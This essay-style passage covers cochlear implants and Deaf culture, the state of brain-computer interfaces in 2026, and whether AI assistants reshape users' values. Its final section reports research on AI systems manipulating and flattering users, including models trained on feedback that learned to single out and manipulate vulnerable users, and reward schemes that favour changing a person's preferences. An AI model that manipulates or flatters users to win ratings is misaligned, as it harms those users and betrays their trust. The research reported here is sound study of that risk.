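### Sparrow's case against funding the research

Sparrow, who is hearing, asks what would follow if Deaf people are right to call themselves a culture. He considers the implant as it is and then a perfect "bionic ear" that gives normal hearing. With the real implant, a child may never hear well enough to take part fully in spoken conversation, and may also miss the early years of signing because her parents and teachers were concentrating on speech. She could end up not fully at home in either culture, which hearing and Deaf people can agree would be a disaster.

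A perfect ear would remove that risk, so parents would only be choosing which culture their child grows up in. On a liberal view like Kymlicka's, as Sparrow presents it, a culture is valuable partly for the range of lives it offers. The hearing world is far bigger and offers more, so withholding the ear might even count as child abuse. On the communitarian view, people want opportunities they consider worthwhile, and their culture shapes which ones those are. Deaf and hearing parents will then rank the two lives differently, with no neutral way to settle it, as with Ruth and Hanna. Sparrow would let each set of parents decide.

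But he sees that this would not save Deaf culture. Suppose a country has 100 deaf babies a year, 90 with hearing parents and 10 with Deaf parents. If every hearing family chooses an implant and every Deaf family refuses one, only 10 children a year join the Deaf community. They will have fewer classmates, friends and possible partners who sign than their parents had, so if they have deaf children, they will have more reason to choose an implant.

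Sparrow therefore shifts the argument to an earlier decision, whether a government should pay to develop the implant. Developing it would probably cause Deaf culture to die out, while hearing culture would carry on without it. He argues that a multicultural state should be extremely reluctant to side with those who would destroy a culture. Hearing parents would have a strong objection if a government stopped them from using an existing device, but they have a weaker claim that it must develop one for them. He accepts that other considerations might outweigh his argument, and he limits it mainly to implants for children who haven't yet learned to speak.

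In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow compares the implant to the Babel fish, a creature from Douglas Adams's novels that translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. He imagines officials giving one to every child of a poor linguistic minority. The children do better in life, but few use their parents' language as adults or teach it to their own children, and within two generations the minority is much smaller. He calls the eventual result ethnocide, the destruction of a people's culture, even though each child may be better off.

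He admits the comparison is imperfect. Implants work much less well than the fish, deafness is arguably a physical dysfunction as well as a mark of membership in Deaf culture, and most deaf children have parents from outside that culture. He also accepts that parents have largely settled the dispute by choosing implants. Deaf organisations can keep opposing the implants and lose touch with many deaf children, or welcome those children and hope they will also sign.

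Sparrow's case for state neutrality has a weakness. A government that funded research on other childhood impairments but refused to fund research on deafness would also be taking a side, by treating deafness as something that needs no remedy. His argument about funding is also of little use once a device exists, as he recognises.

### Levy's reply and Martha's Vineyard

In *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2007) replies that parents have a stronger claim than other people to decide which culture their child joins. A deaf child who grows up in Deaf culture may become somewhat estranged from her hearing family. He thinks refusing to develop the technology would deny parents the means of acting on their claim, so a government would need a very good reason to refuse. He also doubts that Deaf culture differs very deeply from the surrounding one.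 He writes that the loss of Deaf culture would be sad in some ways but not tragic, because the children who might have joined it can expect more choices elsewhere.

Levy assumes too quickly that having a right entitles someone to the means of exercising it. Parents who want to raise a child in their own culture can ask the state not to interfere, but that claim doesn't usually oblige the state to fund new inventions. His appeal to the child's interests is stronger, as long as deafness would still be a disadvantage in a society that treated deaf people fairly.

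Levy argues in *Deafness, culture, and choice* that deafness would still be a disadvantage even if society accommodated it better. Captions, interpreters and email have removed many obstacles, and society could remove more, but deaf people would still miss much of the conversation around them and have fewer jobs to choose from. He doesn't think the limitation is especially severe. When a deaf American couple chose a deaf sperm donor so that their children would be deaf too, he thought they deserved compassion but had made a mistake, because a hearing child would have learned to sign from them anyway and belonged to both cultures.

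*Bioethics and medical/legal considerations on cochlear implants in children* (Miziara et al., 2015) summarises Levy's division of the case against implants into three arguments. One denies that deafness is a disability, another holds that treating it insults deaf people, and a third appeals to the value of Deaf culture. Levy thinks the case has to depend mainly on the third, and he uses the history of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, to argue that it conflicts with the first. Inherited deafness was common on the island, and many hearing residents signed. Levy argues that the main disadvantages of deafness could be removed only if hearing society changed this much, but that deaf people would then have no separate culture. If he is right, Deaf activists can't have both the equality and the culture they want.

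Power and Meier (2024), in *The historical demography of the Martha's Vineyard signing community*, traced 53 deaf residents of the island between 1692 and 1998. They date the signing community to 1785, when the first of several deaf children was born in Chilmark. Hearing islanders sometimes signed even when no deaf person was present. From 1825, deaf islanders attended the American School for the Deaf in Connecticut and soon became part of a wider signing community in New England. So they seem to have been included at home while also having ties with deaf people elsewhere, which Levy's dilemma makes look impossible.

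However, the island is a poor model for a modern country. Chilmark was small, and several of its families had more than one deaf child, so hearing neighbours had good reason to learn to sign. In the general population, only about one baby in a thousand is born with hearing loss, and most hearing people rarely meet anyone who signs. The island community had largely disappeared by the 1950s, long before implants. Power and Meier attribute its decline partly to growing ties to the mainland.

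Hearing parents would bear most of the burden of a ban on implants, as Levy points out, and they owe Deaf culture no more than anyone else does. They want to talk with their child in a language they already know, and they have little time to decide. But they don't always choose with full information. Miziara and colleagues cite one study in which some parents accepted the advice to implant without questioning it, and another that found consent forms dealt almost entirely with the medical risks. A parent could sign such a form without learning much about sign language or meeting a Deaf adult.

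### Teaching both speech and signing

NIDCD reports that children who receive a cochlear implant before 18 months, followed by intensive therapy, hear, understand and speak better than those who receive one later. Some studies have found that these children can develop language about as fast as hearing children, and many do well in ordinary classrooms. But this doesn't mean that all of them do, and a child who progresses at the normal rate can still be behind if she started late. Sparrow notes that results vary widely and that researchers poorly understood why when he was writing.

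Early childhood matters for signing too. If parents wait until a child is five to see whether the implant has worked, and it hasn't, she will have spent those years without full access to any language. Sparrow warns that she may never become fluent in one, with lasting effects on her thinking and education. Miziara and colleagues draw on the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described how the ban on signing in the decades after Milan left deaf people without any language at all. Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a deaf philosopher quoted in Pacific Standard's *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, calls language deprivation "a serious moral harm" and thinks that only partial access to a language is also harmful.

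Miziara and colleagues report that the researcher Patrick Kermit applies the precautionary principle and recommends teaching children with implants both a signed and a spoken language. Suppose 80 of 100 children with implants would learn to speak well and 20 would not, but nobody can tell in advance which. Teaching all 100 to sign would take some of the 80 children's time, but they would gain a second language and the other 20 would have a first. This seems well worth doing unless signing seriously set back the 80 children's speech.

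Sparrow worries that signing could make a child less willing to work at speech, and that parents who have put money and effort into an implant won't want to divide her attention between the two. He acknowledges that these are empirical questions. He also doubts that anyone can be a full member of two cultures that value different things. Levy's comparison with immigrants' children, who often grow up with two languages, is a fair answer, though Deaf people disagree about whether the hearing children of Deaf adults fully belong to the Deaf community. A signing child with an implant might find it easier to belong than they do, since she is deaf whenever she takes the device off.

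Teaching both languages also changes the outlook for the signing community. In the country with 100 deaf babies a year, suppose all 90 hearing families choose implants but half of them also teach their children to sign. Then 55 children a year learn to sign instead of 10. So the community's future depends heavily on what families and schools do after the operation. It isn't clear how many families sign. Howell, Sung and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Australian families of deaf and hard of hearing children* because nobody knew how common Auslan was among Australian families with deaf children.

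A government can therefore support a signing community by paying for Deaf teachers, interpreters and sign classes for parents. In Kymlicka's terms this is an external protection, and it leaves the choice of an implant open. A ban on implants would keep more children in need of signing, but it would deny them hearing that many would be glad to have. Sparrow expects the arrangement to weaken as implants improve, and a much better implant might give families less reason to sign. This has happened more slowly than he feared, because speech recognition in quiet has improved so little in thirty years.

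### How far the comparison applies to unenhanced people

Unenhanced people could decline in much the same way, through reasonable choices that parents make for children too young to decide. Unlike Deaf people, though, they would start as the majority, with schools, workplaces and laws that already suit them. Their children are also unenhanced unless someone intervenes, whereas Deaf culture has always had to draw most of its new members from hearing families. A Deaf community can therefore lose most of its next generation through the choices of parents who have never belonged to it, while the first parents to choose enhancement would be unenhanced themselves.

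Being deaf in a hearing society also has disadvantages that being unenhanced doesn't yet have. A deaf child without an implant may be unable to talk with her grandparents, but a child with an ordinary memory can do nearly everything people around her expect. The case for giving her Hanna's implant is therefore much weaker than the case for giving a deaf child a cochlear implant, though it would grow stronger as more children were enhanced.

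The main lesson Sparrow draws from the dispute is that people who want to limit such a technology have to act early, because most parents will use it once it seems to benefit their children. Deaf people never had the votes to do that. Unenhanced people would have the votes at first, but many of them would be parents who wanted the implant for their children.

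## What brain-computer interfaces can do and whom they change

Hanna's implant is still fictional, and nobody sells a device that gives a healthy person a better memory. The BCIs that surgeons implant today are for people who can't move or speak, and they mainly carry signals out of the brain.

Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance writes in *The Merge* that an accident at a lake in 2016 had left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, and that he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Arbaugh described his life before the implant to Vance: "I just draw in resources, and give nothing out." A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by intending to move it.

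Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and could no longer talk. With an implant from the BrainGate trial, he can now talk through a computer for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

### From nerve signals to movement and speech

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and some neurons in the brain's movement area fire faster when a person tries to move in a certain direction. To train the software, the user watches a cursor and tries to move along with it while the implant records how fast each neuron fires. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and 30 times when the user tries to move right at full speed. If it later fires 25 times a second, the software can guess that the user wants to move right at half speed.

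One neuron is too noisy to rely on, so the software combines many. A simple version estimates the cursor's speed to the right as

v = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − bᵢ)

where rᵢ is neuron i's current firing rate, bᵢ is its rate at rest, and wᵢ is a weight learned in training. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. The user sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as with a mouse.

Recording from more neurons makes the estimate steadier, but with diminishing returns. If the neurons are equally informative and their noise is independent, the typical error shrinks with the square root of their number. Going from 100 neurons to 400 halves the error, and halving it again takes 1,600.

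Speech works similarly, except that the software estimates which sounds the user is trying to make. A language model then chooses the most likely words. If the software can't tell "bat" from "pat" from the signals, the model chooses "bat" after "he swung the". The model makes the output much more accurate, but it could also replace an unusual word the user meant with a common one.

Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons. Electrodes on its surface or in a blood vessel do less damage to brain tissue but pick up the combined activity of many neurons.

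### Who has implants in late 2026

A company usually starts with a small feasibility study. It then runs a pivotal trial and uses the results to apply for permission to sell the device. The table shows four of the main programmes in early December 2026.

| Device | Where the electrodes are | People implanted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Inside the brain | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved in the US |
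| Synchron Stentrode | Inside a blood vessel | 10 with the first version | Enrolment for the second version paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | Inside the brain | At least 1 | Feasibility study recruiting across the US |
| Neuracle NEO | On the brain's outer membrane | 14 paying patients, plus trial participants | On sale in China |

Neuralink announced on 25 November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its pivotal trial, called LINK. The trial will test whether people severely paralysed by ALS can control digital devices by thought. Faisal (2026), in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, reports that enrolment is open but that the company hasn't disclosed how many participants it wants. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved only the trial, and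 the implant remains experimental. Xogene's trial directory lists a separate Neuralink feasibility study for people aged 22 to 75 with severe speech impairments from causes such as ALS or a stroke.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through the jugular vein. In June it was preparing a pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). But on 12 November it stopped enrolling patients in a trial of the second version of its device in the US, Australia and Canada. Huxiu's December 2026 report attributes the pause to the performance of the wire connecting the electrodes to the device's electronics. Synchron, which is also cutting staff, says it has found no safety problem and that the FDA didn't ask for the pause.

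In September, Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used her implant to talk with her grandchildren by phone. Another American company, Precision Neuroscience, makes a thin film of electrodes that rests on the brain's surface. The FDA cleared it in April 2025 to stay in a patient for up to 30 days, a limit that suits hospital monitoring better than everyday use.

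China is ahead in sales. Its regulator approved the NEO implant in March 2026 for people whose spinal injuries have impaired their hands, and a Shanghai hospital implanted the first commercial device in July. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reports 14 sales by 5 December. The 120 patients in its title are all the people in China who have had an implanted BCI for more than a month. Another Chinese implant, from NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July, according to Qi's *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026). But most Chinese BCI companies are still doing research or running trials, according to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026).

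A year after surgery, 81.3% of the people in the NEO study could use their arms and hands significantly better without an external device. This is more surprising than being able to move a cursor with an implant, because it suggests that practising with the implant helped their own nerves recover. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare them with similar patients who did the same exercises without an implant.

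The Chinese total and the participants that Neuralink and Synchron report come to about 160 people, compared with about a million who have received cochlear implants. These people have recovered part of an ability that nearly everyone else has, and none of them threatens Ruth's job.

### Plans for healthy users

Some companies want to put brain-computer interfaces in healthy people. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, told a conference in Seoul in 2025 that he expected someone "otherwise healthy" to get one of its implants in about three to four years, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Fortune reports that Elon Musk, who founded the company, has said everyone will eventually need an interface because merging with machines is the only way to keep up with AI.

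Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge between humans and AI was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in the new company Merge Labs. According to BioWorld, Merge Labs plans to develop brain-computer interfaces that exchange large amounts of information with the brain, work with advanced AI, and are safe and accessible to everyone.

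Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes how its technology might develop. In 2027, a worker wearing a headband looks over plots, and software turns the worker's vague reactions into instructions and sends them to an AI agent every ten seconds. By 2030, AI companies train their models to read the brain signals directly. By 2035, devices also send information into the brain, the AI feels like another limb, and the wearer thinks faster even with it switched off. Bashkansky, who now works at Conduit, calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible.

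Conduit's software uses a person's brain activity to predict the meaning of what they were writing, and represents that meaning as a list of numbers. It then scores how closely this list matches the one for the real text. Bashkansky reports that each tenfold increase in hours of training data raises the score by the same amount. For example, if 1,000 hours gave a score of 0.30 and 10,000 hours gave 0.35, reaching 0.45 would take a million hours.

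Steady improvement is a good sign, but two texts can have similar scores and very different consequences. "Send the letter" and "don't send the letter" are about the same thing but mean opposite things. A better test would measure how often users get the message they meant. It would use software that hasn't seen what they were reading, since the context alone might allow a good guess.

### More electrodes and faster thought

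Musk's argument assumes that the mind is fast and that the mouth and hands hold it back. In July 2026 the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang challenged this assumption. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that people use "bandwidth" for three different quantities, each much smaller than the one before:

- The raw signal that an implant can record.
- The information about the user's mental state that software can extract from it.
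- What the user can choose, confirm and express.

An implant can record far more data than a person's actions convey. One with 1,000 electrodes, each measured 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per measurement, would record 200 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister, whose survey of human behaviour Jiang relies on, found that people typically act on only about 10 bits a second. This figure counts only choices that affect the outcome, so hitting a key harder adds nothing if the text stays the same. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each adds only about one bit because English is so predictable.

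Jiang thinks people can manage with this slow rate because their bodies and surroundings supply much of what an action needs. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism guide the turns themselves. Speech can also convey a lot in a few words because the listener shares the speaker's language and knows the situation.

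More electrodes are useful even when a person makes choices slowly, because the software may need a huge amount of noisy data to identify each choice reliably. How much time they save depends on which step was slowing the person down.

| | Thinking | Expressing it now | Expressing it with an implant | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed person with a mouth stick | 6 seconds | 54 seconds | 4 seconds | Falls from 60 to 10 seconds |
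| Healthy typist | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | Falls from 12 to 10 seconds |

The same implant makes the patient six times as fast but the healthy typist only 1.2 times as fast. Even an implant that took no time could only double the typist's speed. Impressive results in patients are therefore a poor guide to what healthy people would gain.

The calculation assumes that thinking still takes 6 seconds. If people had a much faster stream of finished thoughts that their bodies couldn't express, an implant might transmit it. Jiang doubts that such a stream exists, partly because mammals' brain rhythms have kept similar speeds although their brains differ several thousandfold in size. One suggested reason is that their muscles work at similar speeds, and brains evolved to control muscles. This evidence is indirect, and Jiang accepts that nobody has measured how fast inner thought might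 be.

Jiang makes a stronger point about the need for confirmation. A sensitive enough implant could pick up words that a person was reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. Jiang argues that such a word counts as the person's own message only if they recognise and approve it. Bashkansky's headband has an automatic send setting that skips this step. While the wearer makes coffee and thinks about lunch with a job candidate, the AI starts updating a plot for the lunch. This is harmless if a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes of computing, but few people would want their resignation letter sent this way. Skipping confirmation could therefore save time on minor tasks, but much less on important decisions.

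Putting skills into the brain is also hard. Copying a pianist's brain activity wouldn't make someone else a pianist, because the activity would have to fit the other person's hands, muscles and experience. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning but couldn't replace practice. However, Jiang leaves facts and memories out of this argument, so it gives little reason to think that Hanna's implant, which gives her perfect recall of specimens, is impossible.

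Jiang's account casts doubt on Musk's hope that implants will let people keep pace with AI. Suppose a team of AI agents writes 1,000 pages an hour and Hanna can check 30 of them. If an implant doubled her speed, she could check 60 but would still have to trust the agents on the other 940. To keep up, she would need to think faster, which a faster connection wouldn't let her do.

Hanna may not need to keep up with the agents if she only wants to direct them. A short instruction can start months of work because the AI supplies most of the knowledge, much as a listener does in conversation. But Ruth can type a short instruction too, so for directing agents, the implant gives Hanna only a small advantage over an unenhanced person who uses the same AI.

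### From patients to healthy buyers

Nearly all brain-computer interfaces begin as treatments, as cochlear implants did, but the same hardware can have several uses. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a man whose single implant, made by Cortec, both stimulated his brain to help him recover from a stroke and let him control a computer. Paradromics says it aims to "restore and enhance" human capabilities. Once a regulator has approved an implant for paralysis and surgeons have learned to fit it, selling it to healthy people becomes much easier.

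A trial in patients can show whether the surgery is safe, but not whether it is worthwhile for someone healthy. Arbaugh gained the use of a computer, but a healthy buyer can already use one and would take similar surgical risks to replace a working keyboard.

Emma Gordon and Seth (2024) considered this use in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, before any implanted BCI was on sale. They discuss privacy, autonomy and inequality, and conclude that implants for enhancement raise questions far beyond practical pros and cons, including "who—and what—we are, and ought, to be". For now, the practical questions are more urgent, because they affect people who already have implants and because a healthy person would need answers to them before deciding what sort of person to become.

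The evidence on safety is still thin. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists neurological and wound complications, blood vessel problems, changes in the implanted materials, and the loss of functions that users have come to depend on. Studies are small, sometimes share participants, and rarely follow them long enough. Tu warns against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally safe.

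A study of only a few people can miss a large risk. If 30 people had an implant and none suffered a particular complication, the true risk could still be nearly 10%, since a risk that high would produce no cases among 30 people about one time in twenty. Someone who can't speak might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a botanist with a good job seems to have much less reason to, unless most of her colleagues already have implants.

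Surgery also makes the decision harder to reverse. A user can easily take off a headband, but removing implanted electrodes requires another operation, and researchers have little data from implants that surgeons have removed. Removing the device also may not restore the person's old life. If Hanna had let her own skill at identifying plants fade, she might be worse at her job than Ruth after the removal.

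### Depending on a company

A person with an implant may need its maker to supply software, spare parts and technicians for decades. Synchron's troubles show how quickly a company's plans can change, although there are no reports that its users have lost support.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain-computer interface that warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time. She came to feel that she and the device were one. Then the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Leggett and her husband tried to buy the implant and even offered to remortgage their house, but surgeons removed it against her wishes. Jessica Hamzelou tells her story in *A brain implant changed her life. Then it was removed against her will* (2023), an article in MIT Technology Review.

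When her implant was removed, Leggett lost more than its warnings. She had become more confident with it, and she preferred who she was then. Losing an enhancement that had changed someone's interests, as Hanna's did, could cause the same kind of loss. Such an enhancement could also give its manufacturer great power over users. If Hanna's recall depended on a yearly subscription, the company could raise the price to nearly anything she could pay, because by then her job and her closest interests would depend on that recall.

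This gives unenhanced people one real advantage, since nobody can discontinue Ruth's memory.

Arbaugh knew that the first Neuralink implant would be the worst the company ever made. Healthy people who expect a better version in five years have a reason to wait, which could slow adoption even after the devices become safe.

### Pressure from armies and employers

Jiang's argument suggests that healthy people would gain little speed from an implant, but a small gain can matter in some contests. Software can sometimes predict from brain activity that a person is about to move before the movement starts. Acting on that prediction could save a fifth of a second, which wouldn't help someone writing a letter but might decide a fight between two pilots.

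In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA funded six teams to develop brain-computer interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling drones. Rival armies face much the same choice as two applicants for one job, except that no government has authority over both to enforce a limit. Soldiers have less choice than Ruth, because an employee can resign, while a soldier who refuses an order may be punished.

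In civilian work, headbands are likely to create pressure sooner than implants. An employer who demanded brain surgery would have few applicants, but one who issued headbands might meet little resistance, as with the attention-tracking headsets that Erler and Müller discuss. Pressure could also come from how work tools are designed. In the 2030 that Bashkansky imagines, working with an AI without a headband has become annoying. If software companies designed their products mainly for people who wore headbands, everyone else would be in the position Ruth was in when the herbarium dropped its labels, even if nobody ordered them to wear one.

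### What the public says it wants

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips implanted in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad and the rest weren't sure. But 77% favoured using implants to help paralysed people move.

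The survey is five years old, and AI and implants have both advanced a great deal since. Its respondents also had to imagine a device that nobody had, so their answers are better evidence of how people feel about the idea than of what they would do.

When Pew asked people whether they would want a brain chip themselves, 20% said yes and 78% said no. But those who said no were picturing a world in which hardly anyone had one. If the 20% got the chip, some of those who had declined would have to compete with them for jobs, and might answer differently.

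## Whose values an AI-integrated person acts on

Many people who would refuse a brain chip already let an AI system draft their letters and plan their week. Suppose Hanna's device is one of these systems, on her desk instead of in her head. She consults it before nearly every decision and usually does what it recommends. After a year, she has lost interest in odd specimens. She may have changed her own mind with the help of a good tool, or the tool's designer may have changed it for her. Knowing whether the system is now part of Hanna or a separate influence on her would help us tell which.

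### When a tool becomes part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some of a person's thinking can happen outside the head. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a notebook in which he writes everything he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

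Clark and Chalmers claim that if something in the world does a job that would count as thinking inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Players of the computer game Tetris need about 300 milliseconds to find a button and rotate a falling shape with it, but about 1,000 to rotate the shape in their minds. They often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. If a neural implant did the rotating, most people would call it part of the player's mind, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

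They name four features that make Otto's case convincing, though they think the fourth may not be necessary.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Hanna's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Yes |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes, while the service is running |
| The person automatically accepts it | Yes | Usually |
| The person consciously accepted it in the past | Yes, when he wrote it down | Often not, because the answer is new |

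In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail their tests for counting as part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I." In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he compared fears about AI with Plato's fear that writing would ruin memory, and pointed out that human Go players began to try more original moves after computers surpassed them. But he thinks people need to learn when to trust such systems, and New Scientist reports his concern that these systems make people vulnerable if they fail.

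The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023) considers another possibility, that AI lets people behave as if they were more intelligent without extending their minds. If Hanna forwards the system's identifications to a colleague without reading them, she performs like a better botanist without becoming one. Ruth could lose the curatorship to Hanna whether or not Hanna has become a better botanist.

The difference matters more when someone interferes with the system. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, a company that changed Hanna's assistant overnight would have done something closer to altering her memory than updating a product.

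But even if the system meets their criteria, Hanna may not be acting on her own values. The more automatically she accepts its recommendations, the better it qualifies as part of her mind, and the more easily someone else can use it to steer her. Otto's notebook doesn't have a manufacturer that profits from his choice of museum. So an AI system could be part of Hanna's mind and also a way for someone else to influence her. To find out whether someone is using it that way, she would need to know who can change the system and what they gain from changing it.

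### Help with forming an intention

Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he opens his notebook, but generative AI can help before a person has decided what to do or say. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces the word "midtended" for thinking that falls between a person's intention and an external tool that extends it. Its main examples are drawing and writing. If Hanna types the first words of a condolence letter and the system offers the rest, she may sincerely approve of a sentence she never set out to write. The risks the paper discusses include loss of authenticity, unequal power over what the system generates, and alienation from one's own creative work.

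Brain implants can cause similar doubts. Someone with a speech implant can hear when the software has chosen the wrong word, but the effects of a device that acts on mood are harder to check. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years. He told a focus group that he was no longer sure who he was, and that when he said something inappropriate, he wondered whether the cause was the device, his depression or something deeper about himself.

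He couldn't answer his question by introspection, because the device might have affected the feelings he was examining. A log of the stimulation would record what the device did, but not what he would have said without it.

### Three sets of values an assistant could serve

Computer scientists also compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted otherwise. Most methods of training AI systems to do what people want assume that those wants stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write R_θ(s, a, s′) for how someone in state of mind θ rates an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. The state of mind includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change it.

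Someone then has to choose which θ to use for the ratings. An assistant could add up the ratings Hanna would give with her initial values, with her final values, or with the values she would have had at each point if the assistant had done nothing. Suppose it books either a collecting walk or a session with a map of the continent's flora for each of her free Fridays.

| Values used | Rating of a walk | Rating of a map session | What the assistant books |
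|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna's initial values | 8 | 5 | Walks |
| Her values after a year with the assistant | 3 | 9 | Map sessions |
| Her values after a year without it | 6 | 6 | Either |

The assistant also affects which values she ends up with. Suppose three map sessions are enough to change her values from the first row to the second, while walks leave them as they are. If the assistant is scored by her final values, it scores higher by changing them. It gets 9 for each map session, including the first three, which she didn't enjoy at the time, but only 8 for each walk.

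Scoring each Friday by how she feels that day only delays the problem. Over n Fridays, walks score 8n. Map sessions score 5 on each of the first three Fridays and 9 on each one after that, for a total of 9n − 12. The totals are equal at twelve Fridays, and over any longer period the assistant scores higher by changing her.

Carroll and colleagues use a harsher example. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. After three theories the total is positive, so a system that maximises his ratings as they occur will convert him. The researchers think recommendation systems that maximise clicks resemble this case. They liken the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, to scoring by final values. This training rewards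 flattery if flattery wins people over.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that considers only the next click has no incentive to spend time converting Bob, but offering clickbait still serves its goal well, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses trust later.

Serving the initial values can trap people, although it seems safer. A therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of someone who endorses unhealthy thoughts may keep encouraging those thoughts when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Serving the initial values can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even after he comes to dislike the life.

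Using the values Hanna would have had without the assistant as the standard avoids some of this difficulty, but nobody can observe those values. They also aren't necessarily better, since people use tutors and therapists to change in ways they couldn't manage alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or forbids too much. The most cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. If Hanna would go on a walk anyway, this rule forbids the assistant from booking a map session, because her initial self objects. In several of their examples, the rule allows only inaction. Weighting selves differently, as Pettigrew does, would still reward an assistant for creating selves that are easy to please.

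They also point out that the same numbers can describe both good and bad influence. Bob's ratings could belong to a boy who dreads his first piano lessons and later loves playing. Someone has to judge the change itself, which can't be done mathematically. The researchers are somewhat reassured that people often help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is true, but unlike an AI system, a friend rarely gets to practise on millions of people and keep whatever gets the best ratings.

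Later evidence has made the worry more concrete. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened its other safeguards against flattery.

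### Experiments on opinion and dependence

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation moved people an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the model argued for, and the most persuasive set-up moved them about 16. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

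A model can be even more persuasive if it knows whom it is talking to. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 Americans debate either another person or the model. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it did about as well as people. An assistant that had planned Hanna's weeks for a year would know far more about her, and both experiments used models much weaker than today's.

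People in these studies knew that somebody was arguing with them, but Hanna's assistant can influence her while it helps with something else. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

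People should sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, so a changed opinion isn't evidence of manipulation. A shift of a few points on a political question is also a much smaller change than losing interest in a lifelong passion. To test for a change like Hanna's, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants for a year or more and measure what they cared about before and after.

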